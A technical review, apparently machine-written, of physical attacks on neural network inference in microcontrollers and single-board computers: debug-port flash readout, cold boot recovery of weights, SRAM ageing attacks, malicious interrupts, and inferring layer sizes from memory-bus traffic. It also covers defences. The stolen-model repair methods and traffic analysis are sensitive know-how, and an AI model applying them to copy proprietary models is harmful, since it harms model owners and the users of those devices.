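# Physical memory attacks and malicious interrupts against neural network inference on resource-constrained devices

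## Where a model sits in a small device and who can reach it

A neural network is a series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers, whose results depend on numbers set during training, called weights. Its architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. Training usually takes large computers. Inference, which means running the trained network on an input to get an output, takes far less computing power, and small devices now do a great deal of it. Phones use it to listen for a wake word, cameras to detect people, and sensors to check the sound of a motor for signs of a fault.

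*Benchmarking Ultra-Low-Power µNPUs* (Millar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists predictable delay, privacy, reliability and lower running costs as benefits of running networks on the device. But each sale also gives the customer physical possession of a chip that holds the model's weights, whereas a cloud service's customer only sends inputs and receives outputs.

A model's owner worries about theft. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, give two reasons to keep a model secret. The first is that models are expensive to make, and the search for a good design often costs more than the final training run. The second is that an attacker can use a copy to find adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make the original model produce wrong outputs, or to test whether a particular record was in the training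 data. Users have more to lose from wrong outputs. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, a design for protected inference on microcontrollers, cite remote heart monitoring and cars that brake when a network reports a pedestrian as uses where malware could endanger someone by forging the result.

Researchers have studied these threats unevenly. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on attacks and defences. About a quarter of the attack papers and half of the defence papers dealt with intellectual property theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers covered adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did.

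### Inside a microcontroller

A microcontroller is a single chip with a simple processor, some flash and usually tens to hundreds of kilobytes of RAM. Flash keeps its contents without power, so it holds the program. The RAM is SRAM (static random-access memory), which stores each bit in a small circuit of transistors for as long as the chip has power. SRAM is fast but takes up a lot of silicon, so the chip has little of it. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey, compares typical microcontrollers with a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer that runs Linux and has more than ten thousand times as much memory.

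| Device | Kind | Working memory | Storage | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | Single-board computer | 8 GB | up to 2 TB | 2.4 GHz |
| NUCLEO-L4R5ZI | Microcontroller board | 640 KB | 2 MB | 120 MHz |
| DISCO-F746NG | Microcontroller board | 340 KB | 1 MB | 216 MHz |
| MAX78000 | Microcontroller with accelerator | 128 KB for the processor; 512 KB for data and 442 KB for weights in the accelerator | 512 KB | 100 MHz as tested |

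*The first three rows follow Huckelberry and colleagues, the last Millar and colleagues.*

To fit a network into such a space, developers usually quantise it, storing the weights as small integers, often of 8 bits. They then need software to run it, commonly TensorFlow Lite Micro, an open-source framework from Google. (Its parent for phones, TensorFlow Lite, is now called LiteRT, as *EdgeMark* (2025) notes.) *TensorFlow Lite Micro* (David, Duke and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developer turns the trained model into an array of data and compiles that array into the program. The format needs no unpacking, so the interpreter, which steps through the network, can read the architecture and weights in place. On a plain microcontroller, they can stay in flash before, during and after inference.

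One common method stores the whole model as one contiguous block of readable data. David and colleagues count this as an advantage because a vendor can update the model by replacing the block. The other common method translates the network into dedicated machine code, with layer sizes and weights scattered through the program. This makes the model harder to update and presumably somewhat harder to extract, though a copy of flash still contains all of it.

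Working values are stored separately, in a fixed stretch of memory called the arena, which the application sets aside before the first inference. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022) places the arena in SRAM. The application writes the input, such as a camera image, to the arena. The interpreter then runs the operations in order, and each leaves its result in the arena for the next. After the last operation, the application reads the output, usually a score for each possible answer.

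Because SRAM is scarce, the framework reuses it. It keeps an intermediate result only until the last operation that needs it has run, and then a later result may overwrite it. An attacker who read the SRAM during inference would see the values of the layers running at that moment, but the input might already have been overwritten. To follow a whole inference, the attacker would have to read the SRAM many times, which matters for attacks that interrupt inference.

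Inputs often reach memory without passing through the processor. In *Breaking TinyML* (2026), three microcontroller boards received camera images by direct memory access (DMA), in which a small controller moves data between a peripheral and memory while the processor does other work. The DMA transfer placed each image straight in the network's input buffer. Because other parts of the chip can also read and write memory, a protection that checks only what the processor does will miss their accesses.

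Some owners encrypt the model in flash. The processor cannot multiply encrypted weights, though, so the device has to decrypt them into RAM first, and a readable copy stays there while the network runs. Kiri and colleagues point out that the device then needs memory for both the encrypted copy and the plain one.

Experience with phones suggests that encrypting a model in transit and in storage is not enough to protect it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) examined apps that encrypted their models this way but left them readable once loaded. According to the summary in *NeuroDeX* (2025), 41% of apps with machine learning did not protect their models at all, and attackers could still steal the models from 66% of those that did. Phones are easier to inspect than microcontrollers, so these percentages do not apply to microcontrollers, but a model that is readable once loaded is a weak point on both.

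### External memory and separate accelerators

A single-board computer keeps most of its data outside the processor chip, in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). DRAM stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away and needs constant refreshing. It is cheap and dense, and the operating system can load a network of hundreds of megabytes into it from a memory card. During inference, DRAM holds the network's architecture and weights, the input, and any intermediate values that do not fit in the processor's own small memories.

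Data travels over wires between the processor and a separate memory chip. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) treats the external memory and the connecting bus as exposed even when the processor itself is secure. An attacker who taps the bus can see the data, the addresses, and whether each transfer is a read or a write. Stacking the memory in the same package as the processor prevents this kind of tapping. DRAM charges also fade slowly after power loss, especially in the cold, so an attacker can read the remaining data in a cold boot attack.

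A third arrangement pairs a host with a separate accelerator, a chip built for the multiplications that make up most of a network's computation. *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021) studied a Raspberry Pi with Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. The host stores the model as two files, one for the architecture and one for the weights. Software on the host decrypts them if necessary, interprets them in main memory, and then transfers the network to the stick. (The paper calls that main memory SRAM; on a Raspberry Pi it is DRAM.) The complete model is therefore unencrypted on the host, even though the host never runs it, and the accelerator's own defences do not protect that copy. The host also sends the inputs and receives the results.

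Some microcontrollers now also include accelerators, which add a stage to the process but no exposed wires. Millar and colleagues divide the work on such chips into initialisation, loading of weights and inputs, inference, and post-processing on the ordinary processor. On the MAX78000, loading takes the most time. With one of the chip's two processor cores in charge, loading the data for an image classifier took 44.89 milliseconds and inference took 2.96. The weights exist in both flash and the accelerator's memory, and they are being moved between the two for most of the run. For the classifiers in this benchmark, the ordinary processor converted the raw scores into probabilities, so the scores passed through its memory as well.

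### What happens when an interrupt arrives

An interrupt is a signal that makes the processor pause its current code and run a short routine called a handler. Timers raise interrupts, as do peripherals with new data and DMA controllers that have finished a transfer. Without interrupts, a small device would have to keep checking every sensor in turn.

On the Arm Cortex-M processors in many microcontrollers, the hardware handles most of the switch to an interrupt handler and back. According to Microchip's *Exception Entry*, the processor first copies eight words of its state onto the stack, a region of RAM for temporary data. These include the return address, which is the location of the next instruction in the paused program. The processor also looks up the handler's address in a table, stores a special marker value and starts the handler. Microchip's *Exception Return* explains that when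 the handler ends by jumping to that value, the processor restores the saved state and resumes the paused program. Saving the registers (the processor's own few storage slots) in hardware keeps the delay short, which STMicroelectronics advertises as a strength of its chips.

The paused program does not prepare for the interrupt and, apart from the lost time, continues afterwards as if nothing had happened. This suits inference well because, in TensorFlow Lite Micro, a call to the network blocks the program until the result is ready. David and colleagues accept this because interrupts can still handle anything urgent. Interrupts in the middle of a layer are therefore routine.

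The processor does not clear memory before an interrupt handler runs. The weights stay in place, the arena holds partial results, and part of the processor's state has been saved to RAM. A handler with the same access rights as the paused program can read all of it. A hostile interrupt uses this ordinary mechanism, but an attacker triggers it at a chosen moment to observe or disturb other code. In the extreme case, called single-stepping, interrupts arrive so often that protected code advances about one instruction at a time.

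### TrustZone's two worlds

The usual defence against untrusted software on the same chip is a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose code and data other software cannot read or change. Arm's version, TrustZone, divides a chip into a Secure World for a small body of trusted code, such as key storage, and a Normal World for the operating system and applications. TrustZone-A is for the larger processors in phones and single-board computers, and TrustZone-M is for microcontrollers. The two look similar from outside, but Arm says they work very differently underneath, because a microcontroller has to respond quickly and use little power. TrustZone-A switches between worlds through a more privileged layer of software, whereas TrustZone-M lets code in one world call code in the other directly.

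What TrustZone-M divides is the map of memory. Each region of code, data or peripherals counts as secure, non-secure, or non-secure callable. Two units inside the processor settle which:

- The implementation-defined attribution unit (IDAU) carries the chip maker's own division. On one recent chip, Nordic Semiconductor's *TrustZone security* describes it as preset in hardware and closed to the user.
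- The security attribution unit (SAU) belongs to the software in the Secure World, which sets it at start-up and can change it later, so the same stretch of RAM may be secure at one time and not at another.

Code in the Normal World can enter the Secure World only through gates in non-secure callable regions, so it can request a service but can't jump into the middle of it. Software in the secure state, however, can reach every region, according to a presentation for developers by Arm (2016).

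Both units sit between the processor and the bus, so they cannot control DMA transfers that start elsewhere. Arm's designs can add a memory protection controller between the bus and the memory. Arm states that non-secure code can run from a region of SRAM only if both units and this controller mark it non-secure. Whether DMA can cross the boundary therefore depends on the rest of the chip. Kiri and colleagues have to assume a DMA controller with security settings, which their test board has. *SoK* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a broad study of Cortex-M security, found no standard unit for restricting DMA in this processor family, only manufacturers' own versions on some of the latest devices.

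Ordinary software cannot directly read a model inside the Secure World. Space there is limited, since secure RAM on these chips often amounts to tens of kilobytes. TrustZone-M also does not encrypt secure memory, so Tan and colleagues warn that a cold boot attack can still copy its contents. Many small devices do not have TrustZone.

### Three attackers

Published attacks assume different kinds of access. The attacker may hold the device, control its operating system, or only run a program on it, and we can infer little about one case from a result for another.

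Whoever holds the device can open the case, connect to the debug port, remove the memory card, measure power use or put probes on the circuit board. On a single-board computer, they can reach the stored files, the DRAM and the bus. On a microcontroller, everything is inside one chip, and the debug port is the obvious way to reach it. Many chips offer readback protection, which stops a debugger from reading the memory. Tan and colleagues collected 1,797 pieces of real Cortex-M firmware. They could check for this protection in 1,458 of them, all for Nordic chips, and found it switched on in only 32.

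Deeper physical access takes more money and skill. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) ranks physical access from measurements near the device, through probing of the board, to opening the chip, which needs a specialised laboratory and often destroys the sample. Won and colleagues estimate that stealing a model through its electromagnetic emissions takes $10,000 to $100,000 of equipment and that stealing it by precise fault injection takes more than $100,000, while a cold boot attack takes less than $10. Attackers can therefore use cheap methods on boards with exposed memory or chips with open debug ports, and are left with the expensive ones for devices that keep memory inside the chip and lock the debug ports.

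An attacker can take control of the operating system without touching the device, for example through malware or a flaw in a network service. This attacker can read all Normal World memory, feed the neural network any input, alter its output, program DMA transfers and decide when interrupts occur. Lee and colleagues note that where a host feeds an accelerator, such control already exposes the data that start from the host, without an attack on the accelerator. If the model sits in the Secure World, the attacker cannot read it directly but can still influence when the protected code runs, when it pauses, and what else is using the chip at that moment.

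An attacker who runs ordinary code has the least power on a Linux board, where a memory management unit gives each program its own view of memory that excludes other programs' models. Such an attacker can send queries, if the application allows them, and look for side channels, which are leaks through timing or shared hardware. Isakov and colleagues describe attacks that watch the processor's cache, a small fast memory that programs share, to infer the sizes of a network's matrix multiplications. This reveals the architecture but typically not the weights. They expect such attacks to matter less on edge devices than in data centres, since an edge device usually serves one user.

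On microcontrollers, the distinction between these last two attackers often disappears. Cortex-M chips have no memory management unit. They may have a simpler memory protection unit, and they can run code at a lower privilege level, but developers have to use these features. Of the 1,797 firmware samples that Tan and colleagues examined, only 10 ran any code unprivileged, and 1,773 left the memory protection unit unused. Without these protections, a flaw in a Bluetooth routine could expose the model as completely as control of the operating system would. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is weighted heavily toward one maker, so the exact share is uncertain, but a more balanced sample would have to look very different to change the conclusion.

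Real attackers also combine roles. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, the typical attacker is a phone's owner who installs an app and inspects its memory with standard tools. Kiri and colleagues assume an attacker who controls all the untrusted software and can also copy the flash, but they exclude side channels and fault injection. A claim that a design "protects the model" therefore applies only to the attacks its threat model includes.

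### Four grades of theft

A stolen model can be useful even if it isn't a perfect copy. Jagielski and colleagues rank stolen models by how closely the copy Ô matches the original O.

*Exact* extraction yields the same architecture and weights as the original model. *Functionally equivalent* extraction requires only that the copy Ô match the original O on every possible input x, so that Ô(x) = O(x). In *fidelity* extraction, the attacker tries to maximise the probability that Ô and O give the same answer on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution, and repeating the original's mistakes counts as success. In *task accuracy* extraction, the copy only has to be right about as often as the original, and may make mistakes on different inputs.

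Exact and functionally equivalent copies differ because many sets of weights compute the same function. In a common type of network, doubling all the weights and the bias leading into a neuron and halving the weights leading out leaves every output unchanged. An attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell such versions apart, so Jagielski and colleagues treat exact extraction as unattainable for such an attacker. Reading the weights from memory removes that obstacle, but the recovered data may contain errors, so Won and colleagues class their cold boot result as high fidelity rather than exact.

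Copies trained on a model's answers tend not to match the original completely. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and the training settings, yet the best copy agreed with the original only 93.4% of the time. Complete equivalence is also hard to confirm. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks agree on all inputs is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Experiments therefore measure fidelity on a set of test inputs, and there is no fixed threshold for "high" fidelity.

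Fidelity and accuracy can differ considerably. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, a copy that repeats all its answers, including the errors, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. Another copy might also get 90 right but fail on ten different images. It would be just as good a product, but it would agree with the original on only 80 images, and adversarial examples computed on it would be less likely to fool the original. For damaged copies, papers often report the relative accuracy drop, which is the accuracy lost as a fraction of the original's accuracy. A fall from 90% to 81% is a relative drop of 0.1.

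## Reading a model from flash or from memory after power loss

On a plain microcontroller, the simplest way to steal a model is to copy the flash. The code around the model is small and hardly varies with the model's size. *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems* (2026) compared three sizes of a network that recognises spoken keywords, and this code took up about 79 KB in all three.

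Huckelberry and colleagues rate the severity of extraction through the debug port at 4.6 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry scale. Attacks that need physical access score lower on this scale. That makes sense for a server in a locked room, but less so for a camera, because anyone who buys one has physical access to it.

Few developers seem to switch on readback protection, and its coverage varies even within one maker's range. On STMicroelectronics chips, the highest level blocks debugger access to both flash and SRAM, but Huckelberry and colleagues report that on the smallest chips, built around the Cortex-M0+ processor, it covers only the flash. If a developer encrypts a model in flash on such a chip and decrypts it into SRAM, the decrypted model is in unprotected memory.

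The protection can also fail. *One Exploit to Rule them All?* (2020) examined microcontrollers sold as replacements for STMicroelectronics parts. With protection on, none let a debugger read the flash directly, but two had other flaws that let an attacker extract the whole firmware, one within a minute and the other within ten.

Some chips offer a stricter protection called execute-only memory, which the processor can run as code but other software cannot read as data. It suits secret algorithms better than neural networks, because an interpreter has to read the weights as data. A network compiled to machine code, with its weights inside the instructions, could in principle use it, but on some Cortex-M0+ chips the protected region holds at most 512 bytes. *Taking a Look into Execute-Only Memory* (2019) found that most of the devices analysed allowed attacks that reconstruct the hidden code.

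### Encrypted files and readable memory

Encrypting the stored model stops an attacker from reading it from a simple copy of the flash or memory card, as long as the key is not stored beside it, but does not protect the decrypted copy in RAM. OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running networks on its hardware, is a typical case. It provides no encryption, so developers have to add it, and the method recommended in OpenVINO's security guide is to decrypt the model into a temporary block of memory before loading it. Intel acknowledged in 2022 that this leaves the model and its intermediate data in the host's memory or file system during inference, where malicious software can reach them.

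An attacker who has the device but not the password cannot run software on it while the owner's system is running. Cutting the power stops that system but, contrary to what people long assumed, does not immediately erase the memory.

### Why DRAM keeps data without power

DRAM has to rewrite every cell at fixed intervals, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds, before too much of its charge leaks away. That interval is chosen to suit the leakiest cells. Most others keep their data much longer, according to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023). This persistence is called data remanence.

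Cooling the memory extends how long it retains data after power loss, because charge leaks more slowly from a cold cell. A cell reads correctly until its charge falls past the threshold that separates a 1 from a 0, so a partly drained memory can still return nearly perfect data.

Halderman and colleagues introduced the cold boot attack in 2008 to recover encryption keys. According to *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026), they cooled memory chips to −50 °C and found that 99.9% of the data survived for at least a minute. An attacker can move a cold memory module to another computer to read it. If the memory is soldered in place, the attacker can instead restart the same device with different software that copies the old contents before anything overwrites them.

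Newer memory systems scramble the data they store, mainly for electrical reasons. *Bringing Forensic Readiness to Modern Computer Firmware* (2025) concludes that scrambling has not proved an effective protection, and its tool for collecting evidence from computers relies on the cold boot principle.

### DeepFreeze

Won and colleagues carried out the main experiment on neural networks in 2021. They attacked the main memory of a Raspberry Pi Model B+, the host for Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2. They assumed that the owner had set a password and encrypted both the memory card and the model files. The team cooled the memory while the device was in use, interrupted the power and restarted the board with their own software. The Pi's start-up code initialises one of the processor's caches but leaves the main memory unchanged.

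The paper mislabels this DRAM as SRAM. This matters to anyone applying the result elsewhere, because the SRAM in the same kind of board behaves quite differently when cold.

The researchers attacked six small image classifiers 100 times each. All six were trained to sort photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set, into ten classes. They recovered the architecture correctly every time, because it is stored as a structured text file with a limited vocabulary, so a damaged word is easy to spot and correct. Weights are harder to correct, since almost any pattern of bits is a valid number. Even so, the relative accuracy drop never exceeded 0.005, which would take a network from 80% to 79.6%. In some runs the errors slightly improved accuracy.

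How many weights were wrong is less certain. The paper puts the share at 0.04%, but it also gives the chance that any one bit flips: 0.00027% for a 1 that becomes a 0, and 0.000009% for a 0 that becomes a 1. Each weight has 32 bits. If half of them are 1s, the expected number of flips per weight is

16 × 0.0000027 + 16 × 0.00000009 ≈ 0.000045

That would make about 0.0045% of the weights wrong, a ninth of the stated share. Even if every bit were a 1, less than 0.009% would be wrong. The two figures may come from different measurements, but by either one the model is only lightly damaged.

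The good result depended on keeping the chip cold. At −30 °C, 99.96% of the data survived, compared with 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. If these percentages count matching bits, 62% is not far above chance, because random bits would match the original about half the time. The chip warmed quickly in the 24 °C room, so a slightly slower attempt could have yielded a much poorer copy.

Repeating the attack and taking the most common value for each bit did not help, because the errors often hit the same positions. Over five trials at −30 °C, majority voting left the error rate at about 0.04%. Won and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the memory chip, which fits the physics because the leakiest cells fail first each time.

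For one of the six networks, LeNet-5, the team also used adversarial examples to test the copy's fidelity. On average, 97.66% of the examples that fooled the original also fooled the copy. An attacker would do the reverse, preparing examples on the copy and using them against the original. The direction probably makes little difference when the two networks are this similar, but the team did not test this.

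The copies were much less useful for model inversion, which tries to reconstruct typical training data from a model. The researchers generated images from a copy and used the original to classify them. Images generated from the original scored 0.91. Those from the damaged copies scored 47% lower on average, and individual results ranged from 0 to 0.87 depending on which bits had flipped. A few wrong weights that barely affected classification could therefore ruin an inversion. Such errors don't reliably protect the training data, though, since the best copy did almost as well as the original.

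### What one wrong bit does to a weight

The networks in this experiment stored weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Each has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its scale as a power of two, and 23 mantissa bits for the finer digits. Many small devices instead use 8-bit integers and multiply each by a fixed step. With a step of 1/128, the integers cover the range from −1 to just under 1, and 64 stands for 0.5. Bit errors affect a weight of 0.5 very differently in the two formats.

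| Format | Bit that flips | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest mantissa bit | 0.50000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 0.508 | 0.008 |
| 8-bit integer | Top bit | −0.5 | 1.0 |

Most bits of a floating-point weight are mantissa bits, and flipping one usually has almost no effect. Flipping an exponent bit, however, can make the weight large enough to dominate the rest of the layer. An integer weight has no bit as harmless as the lowest mantissa bit, but a single flip changes it by at most half the format's range.

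Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, put this into an equation. A neuron multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get y. Suppose the weights are B-bit integers and every bit flips independently with probability p, which changes the sum to y′. The expected squared error is

E[(y′ − y)²] = p(1 − p) · (4ᴮ − 1)/3 · Σxᵢ² + p² · (Σxᵢ(1 + 2wᵢ))²

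When flips are rare, the first term dominates. For 8-bit weights, (4⁸ − 1)/3 is 21,845, almost exactly a third of 256², the square of the number of values the format can hold. The typical error in one weight is therefore about √(p/3) of the format's range, or roughly 6% when one bit in a hundred flips. Using more bits for the same range barely changes this fraction. A narrower range reduces the error itself, so *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) fits the range to each layer separately.

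Floating-point weights have no comparable ceiling. *Implications of Noise in Resistive Memory on Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Emonds, Xi and Fröning, 2024) reports simulations in which the accuracy of classifiers using 32-bit floating-point numbers fell from normal to chance level as the probability of a bit flip rose from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand. With the sign and exponent bits spared, accuracy held until about one bit in ten was flipping. Networks with 8-bit integers tolerated roughly a thousand times as many errors as those with 32-bit numbers. The simulated errors affected intermediate results, not weights, so the thresholds do not carry over directly to a stolen model, but errors in the exponent should still do more damage than errors in the mantissa.

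Independent flips also describe decaying DRAM poorly, because one direction is much more common. In the measurements by Won and colleagues, a 1 was thirty times as likely to become a 0 as the reverse. This favoured the attacker, because the top exponent bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2, so the disastrous flip in the table needs the rarer change. A 1 that becomes a 0 in the exponent only shrinks the weight, and a weight of 0.5 can lose at most 0.5 that way. *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks* (2020) tested the two directions separately on a larger CIFAR-10 classifier. Its performance dropped very sharply when errors turned 0s into 1s in the exponent, but hardly changed when they turned 1s into 0s. Memory that decayed mainly towards 1 would presumably yield worse copies at the same error rate.

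Trained weights are usually small numbers, so an attacker can also recognize a value near 10³⁸ as an error. Won and colleagues brought such extreme weights back into a plausible range before measuring accuracy. Checking for extreme values finds nothing in an 8-bit model, where every value is plausible. Each error in such a model does less harm but is harder to spot, and no cold boot experiment has measured the net effect.

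### Repairing a badly damaged copy

Earlier cold boot studies reported far more decay, with up to 1% of 1s and 0.1% of 0s flipping. At those rates, about one 32-bit weight in six contains at least one wrong bit. Won and colleagues repeated their analysis with these figures and found relative accuracy drops of up to 0.7, which would reduce a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 24%.

They attribute this loss mainly to mantissa errors, which are numerous and hard to detect. This is doubtful because networks tolerated far more mantissa errors in simulations by Emonds and colleagues. Sign and exponent errors that leave a weight wrong but plausible seem a more likely cause.

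To repair the damaged copy, the team used knowledge distillation, which meant training the copy (the student) to reproduce the scores of the original network (the teacher). This works without the original training data, but the attacker needs a working device that returns a score for every class and answers thousands of queries. The team tried the standard method and a variant that leaves a random selection of weights unchanged at each step. The table gives the variant's results for the CIFAR-10 models, as relative accuracy drops.

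| Model | 5,000 original training images | 5,000 other images | 10,000 other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.053 |
| Base Wide | 0.109 | 0.136 | 0.082 |
| Base with dropout | 0.077 | 0.092 | 0.056 |
| Base with PReLU | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.052 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.042 | 0.045 | 0.036 |
| LeNet-5 with dropout | 0.045 | 0.037 | 0.031 |

*Results from Won and colleagues. The other images came from STL10, a collection of similar photographs.*

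According to the paper, distillation brings the drop under 10%. This holds for all six models with 10,000 images from the other collection, and for five of them in every setting. The exception is Base Wide, whose drop was between 0.109 and 0.136 across both methods in the two settings with 5,000 images. The paper also reports that the original training data gave the best results, but in this table 10,000 images from the other collection gave better results than 5,000 original ones for every model. Keeping the training data secret therefore gives the owner little protection.

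Other networks gave similar results. Models that read handwritten digits, an easier task, ended within 0.034 of their original accuracy. Three larger networks adapted from public models ended between 0.029 and 0.099 below theirs. For networks adapted this way, the attacker can download most of the weights and has to recover only the final layers.

To test whether the stolen weights helped, the researchers also trained the recovered architecture from scratch. With 5,000 original images, three of the models had relative accuracy drops of 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.036 to 0.07 after distillation. Several other entries are above 1, which is impossible for a relative accuracy drop, so they are probably percentages. The networks trained from scratch seem to have lacked both the damaged weights and the original model's scores, so the comparison shows that the full attack beats retraining on a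 small data set, but not how much the weights contributed.

A repaired copy is also less faithful than an undamaged one. For LeNet-5, transfer of adversarial examples fell to 81.78% or 89.20%, depending on how strongly the examples altered the image. The student had learned to behave similarly to the original model, but in some layers the difference between its weights and the originals was larger than the originals themselves.

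### Memory inside the chip

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on a newer board or DRAM generation. Later research has instead focused on SRAM, the only working memory in most microcontrollers.

Cooling SRAM does little to preserve its data after a power loss. An SRAM cell stores its bit in two circuits that hold each other's state, and it has so little capacitance that it loses the bit almost as soon as the power goes. Mahmod and Hicks (2022), in *SRAM Has No Chill*, cooled a Raspberry Pi 4 and briefly cut its power. Even at −40 °C, about half the bits in the processor's caches were wrong afterwards, which is no better than chance. Earlier work had kept some SRAM data for a few milliseconds, but only below −110 °C.

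The same researchers then kept the data by leaving the memory powered while they restarted the rest of the chip, which is possible because modern processors often power their memory and cores separately. Small caches on two Raspberry Pi models kept their contents without error. When an ordinary Linux program filled the whole data cache of a Pi 4, the attack recovered between 86% and 92% of the program's data, because other processes had overwritten the rest. In a multimedia chip with 128 KB of internal RAM, 2.7% of the data was wrong, mostly where the start-up code had used the memory. The attack works only on chips whose memory has a separate supply that an attacker can reach from the circuit board.

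A slower effect leaves traces even after software has erased the memory. A transistor that stays switched on ages slightly, which can change the value an SRAM cell takes when it next powers up. Such an imprint normally takes decades to form, but in *UnTrustZone*, Mahmod and Hicks used heat and raised voltage to produce it in less than a day. They recovered up to 98% of the stored data across 13 devices from eight manufacturers. Their targets included an encryption key and proprietary firmware that TrustZone protected. They recovered the key with 97.2% accuracy and the firmware with up to 95.82% accuracy.

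Neither study attacked a neural network, and the consequences for one depend on what its device keeps in SRAM. On a plain microcontroller, intermediate results change constantly, so the ageing method would recover little from them. But weights decrypted into SRAM or held in an accelerator's own memory don't change while the network is loaded. If the accuracy figures count bits, the accuracy reported for firmware would leave an error in nearly three out of ten 8-bit weights. Nobody has tested how well a network copied with that many errors would work.

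### Clearing memory at start-up and other fixes

Won and colleagues reported their findings to Intel in March 2021. Intel recommended secure hardware enclaves (also called trusted execution environments), and its 2022 article also advises developers to decrypt and run models inside one. Intel's version, SGX, exists only on Intel processors, and the Raspberry Pi uses an Arm processor. Arm's TrustZone would not be a full substitute because, as Huckelberry and colleagues note, it does not encrypt the data it protects. That data is therefore open to a cold boot attack.

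Won and colleagues also proposed using enclaves, computing directly on an encrypted model, and clearing the memory each time the device starts, but they didn't test any of these.

The accelerator, Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, is now obsolete. Intel took the last orders in February 2022 and limited OpenVINO support to the 2022.3 series of releases. Technical support ended in June 2023 and warranty support a year later, according to Intel's product page. The attack remains relevant because it read the host's memory without accessing the stick. Any board that holds a decrypted model in DRAM and starts up without clearing that memory has the same weakness.

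Clearing memory is the simplest of the proposed fixes. Arm's *SRAM Aging Attacks* (2023) recommends that chips counter the ageing attack by overwriting SRAM and caches with zeros at restart, or by blocking all access to memory that software has not yet initialised. Arm considers the attack outside TrustZone's intended scope and rates its likelihood as low. It also notes that many microcontrollers run their firmware directly from flash, where this attack cannot reach it.

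Clearing SRAM at startup seems to add little delay for a device that runs neural networks. *UnTrustZone* puts the time to clear 320 KB on a 96 MHz microcontroller at 640 microseconds and calls this a significant delay for embedded applications. But the MAX78000 took about 70 times as long just to load the data for one image classification, and clearing happens only once per start. Clearing the memory too early also destroys its random power-up state, which some security features use as a fingerprint or a source of random numbers.

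Clearing memory works only if the attacker cannot skip it. If replaceable start-up software does the clearing, an attacker who can start the device with other software can avoid it. Arm therefore says that nobody should be able to disable or erase the clearing code. Requiring the device to start only software with a valid signature serves the same purpose, but *SRAM Has No Chill* notes that not all devices support this and that it complicates later updates.

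An attacker can also move removable DRAM to another machine, where the original device's start-up code never runs. *CODIC* (2021) proposes memory chips that destroy their own contents whenever they power on and accept no commands until they have finished. The design is meant for low-cost devices on which memory encryption is impractical.

All these measures depend on the attacker having to restart the chip and read the memory through software. *Chypothermia* (2026) describes an attack that instead freezes a chip's state in extreme cold and measures the stored values physically, without running any code on the chip, so a routine that clears memory at start-up would never run.

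## Observing and encrypting traffic to external memory

An attacker who taps the memory bus can record the address, direction (read or write), data and timing of every transfer during inference, whereas a cold boot attack copies the memory once, after the power is cut. Bus tapping applies to single-board computers, accelerators with their own DRAM, and microcontrollers that use external storage.

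Weights that don't fit on the chip have to cross the memory bus during inference, so a probe on an unencrypted bus can capture the whole model. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) treats the bus as the weak point of devices that their owners can take apart, such as self-driving cars. Encrypting the data prevents this theft, but it doesn't hide the address, direction or timing of each transfer, which reveal a good deal about the model's architecture.

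### Why layer sizes show up in the traffic

For example, a small network might sort 32 × 32 greyscale images into 64 classes using two fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. The first layer turns 1,024 pixel values into 128 results, and the second turns those into 64 scores. Each value takes one byte. If the accelerator keeps everything in external memory and reads each value once, an observer would see the following traffic, even with encryption on.

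| Order | Access | Memory region | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | A | 1,024 |
| 2 | Read | B | 131,072 |
| 3 | Write | C | 128 |
| 4 | Read | C | 128 |
| 5 | Read | D | 8,192 |
| 6 | Write | E | 64 |

The accelerator never writes to B or D, so these regions probably hold weights. It writes to C and then reads the same addresses, so C holds the output of one layer, which is the input of the next. Apart from a few extra constants, a fully connected layer has one weight for each input-output pair. The first layer should therefore have 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 weights and the second 128 × 64 = 8,192, which are exactly the amounts read from B and D.

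Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, are harder to pin down because they use the same weights at many positions. An output of 4,096 bytes could be 16 grids of 16 × 16 values or 64 grids of 8 × 8. But the sizes also have to fit together. If the input is I values wide, the filter K wide, the padding on each side P and the step between positions S, the output width is

⌊(I + 2P − K)/S⌋ + 1

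and the output of one layer is the input of the next. These conditions rule out many combinations. Caches make the observer's job harder, since values that stay in a cache never appear on the bus.

### Recovering architectures from a graphics card

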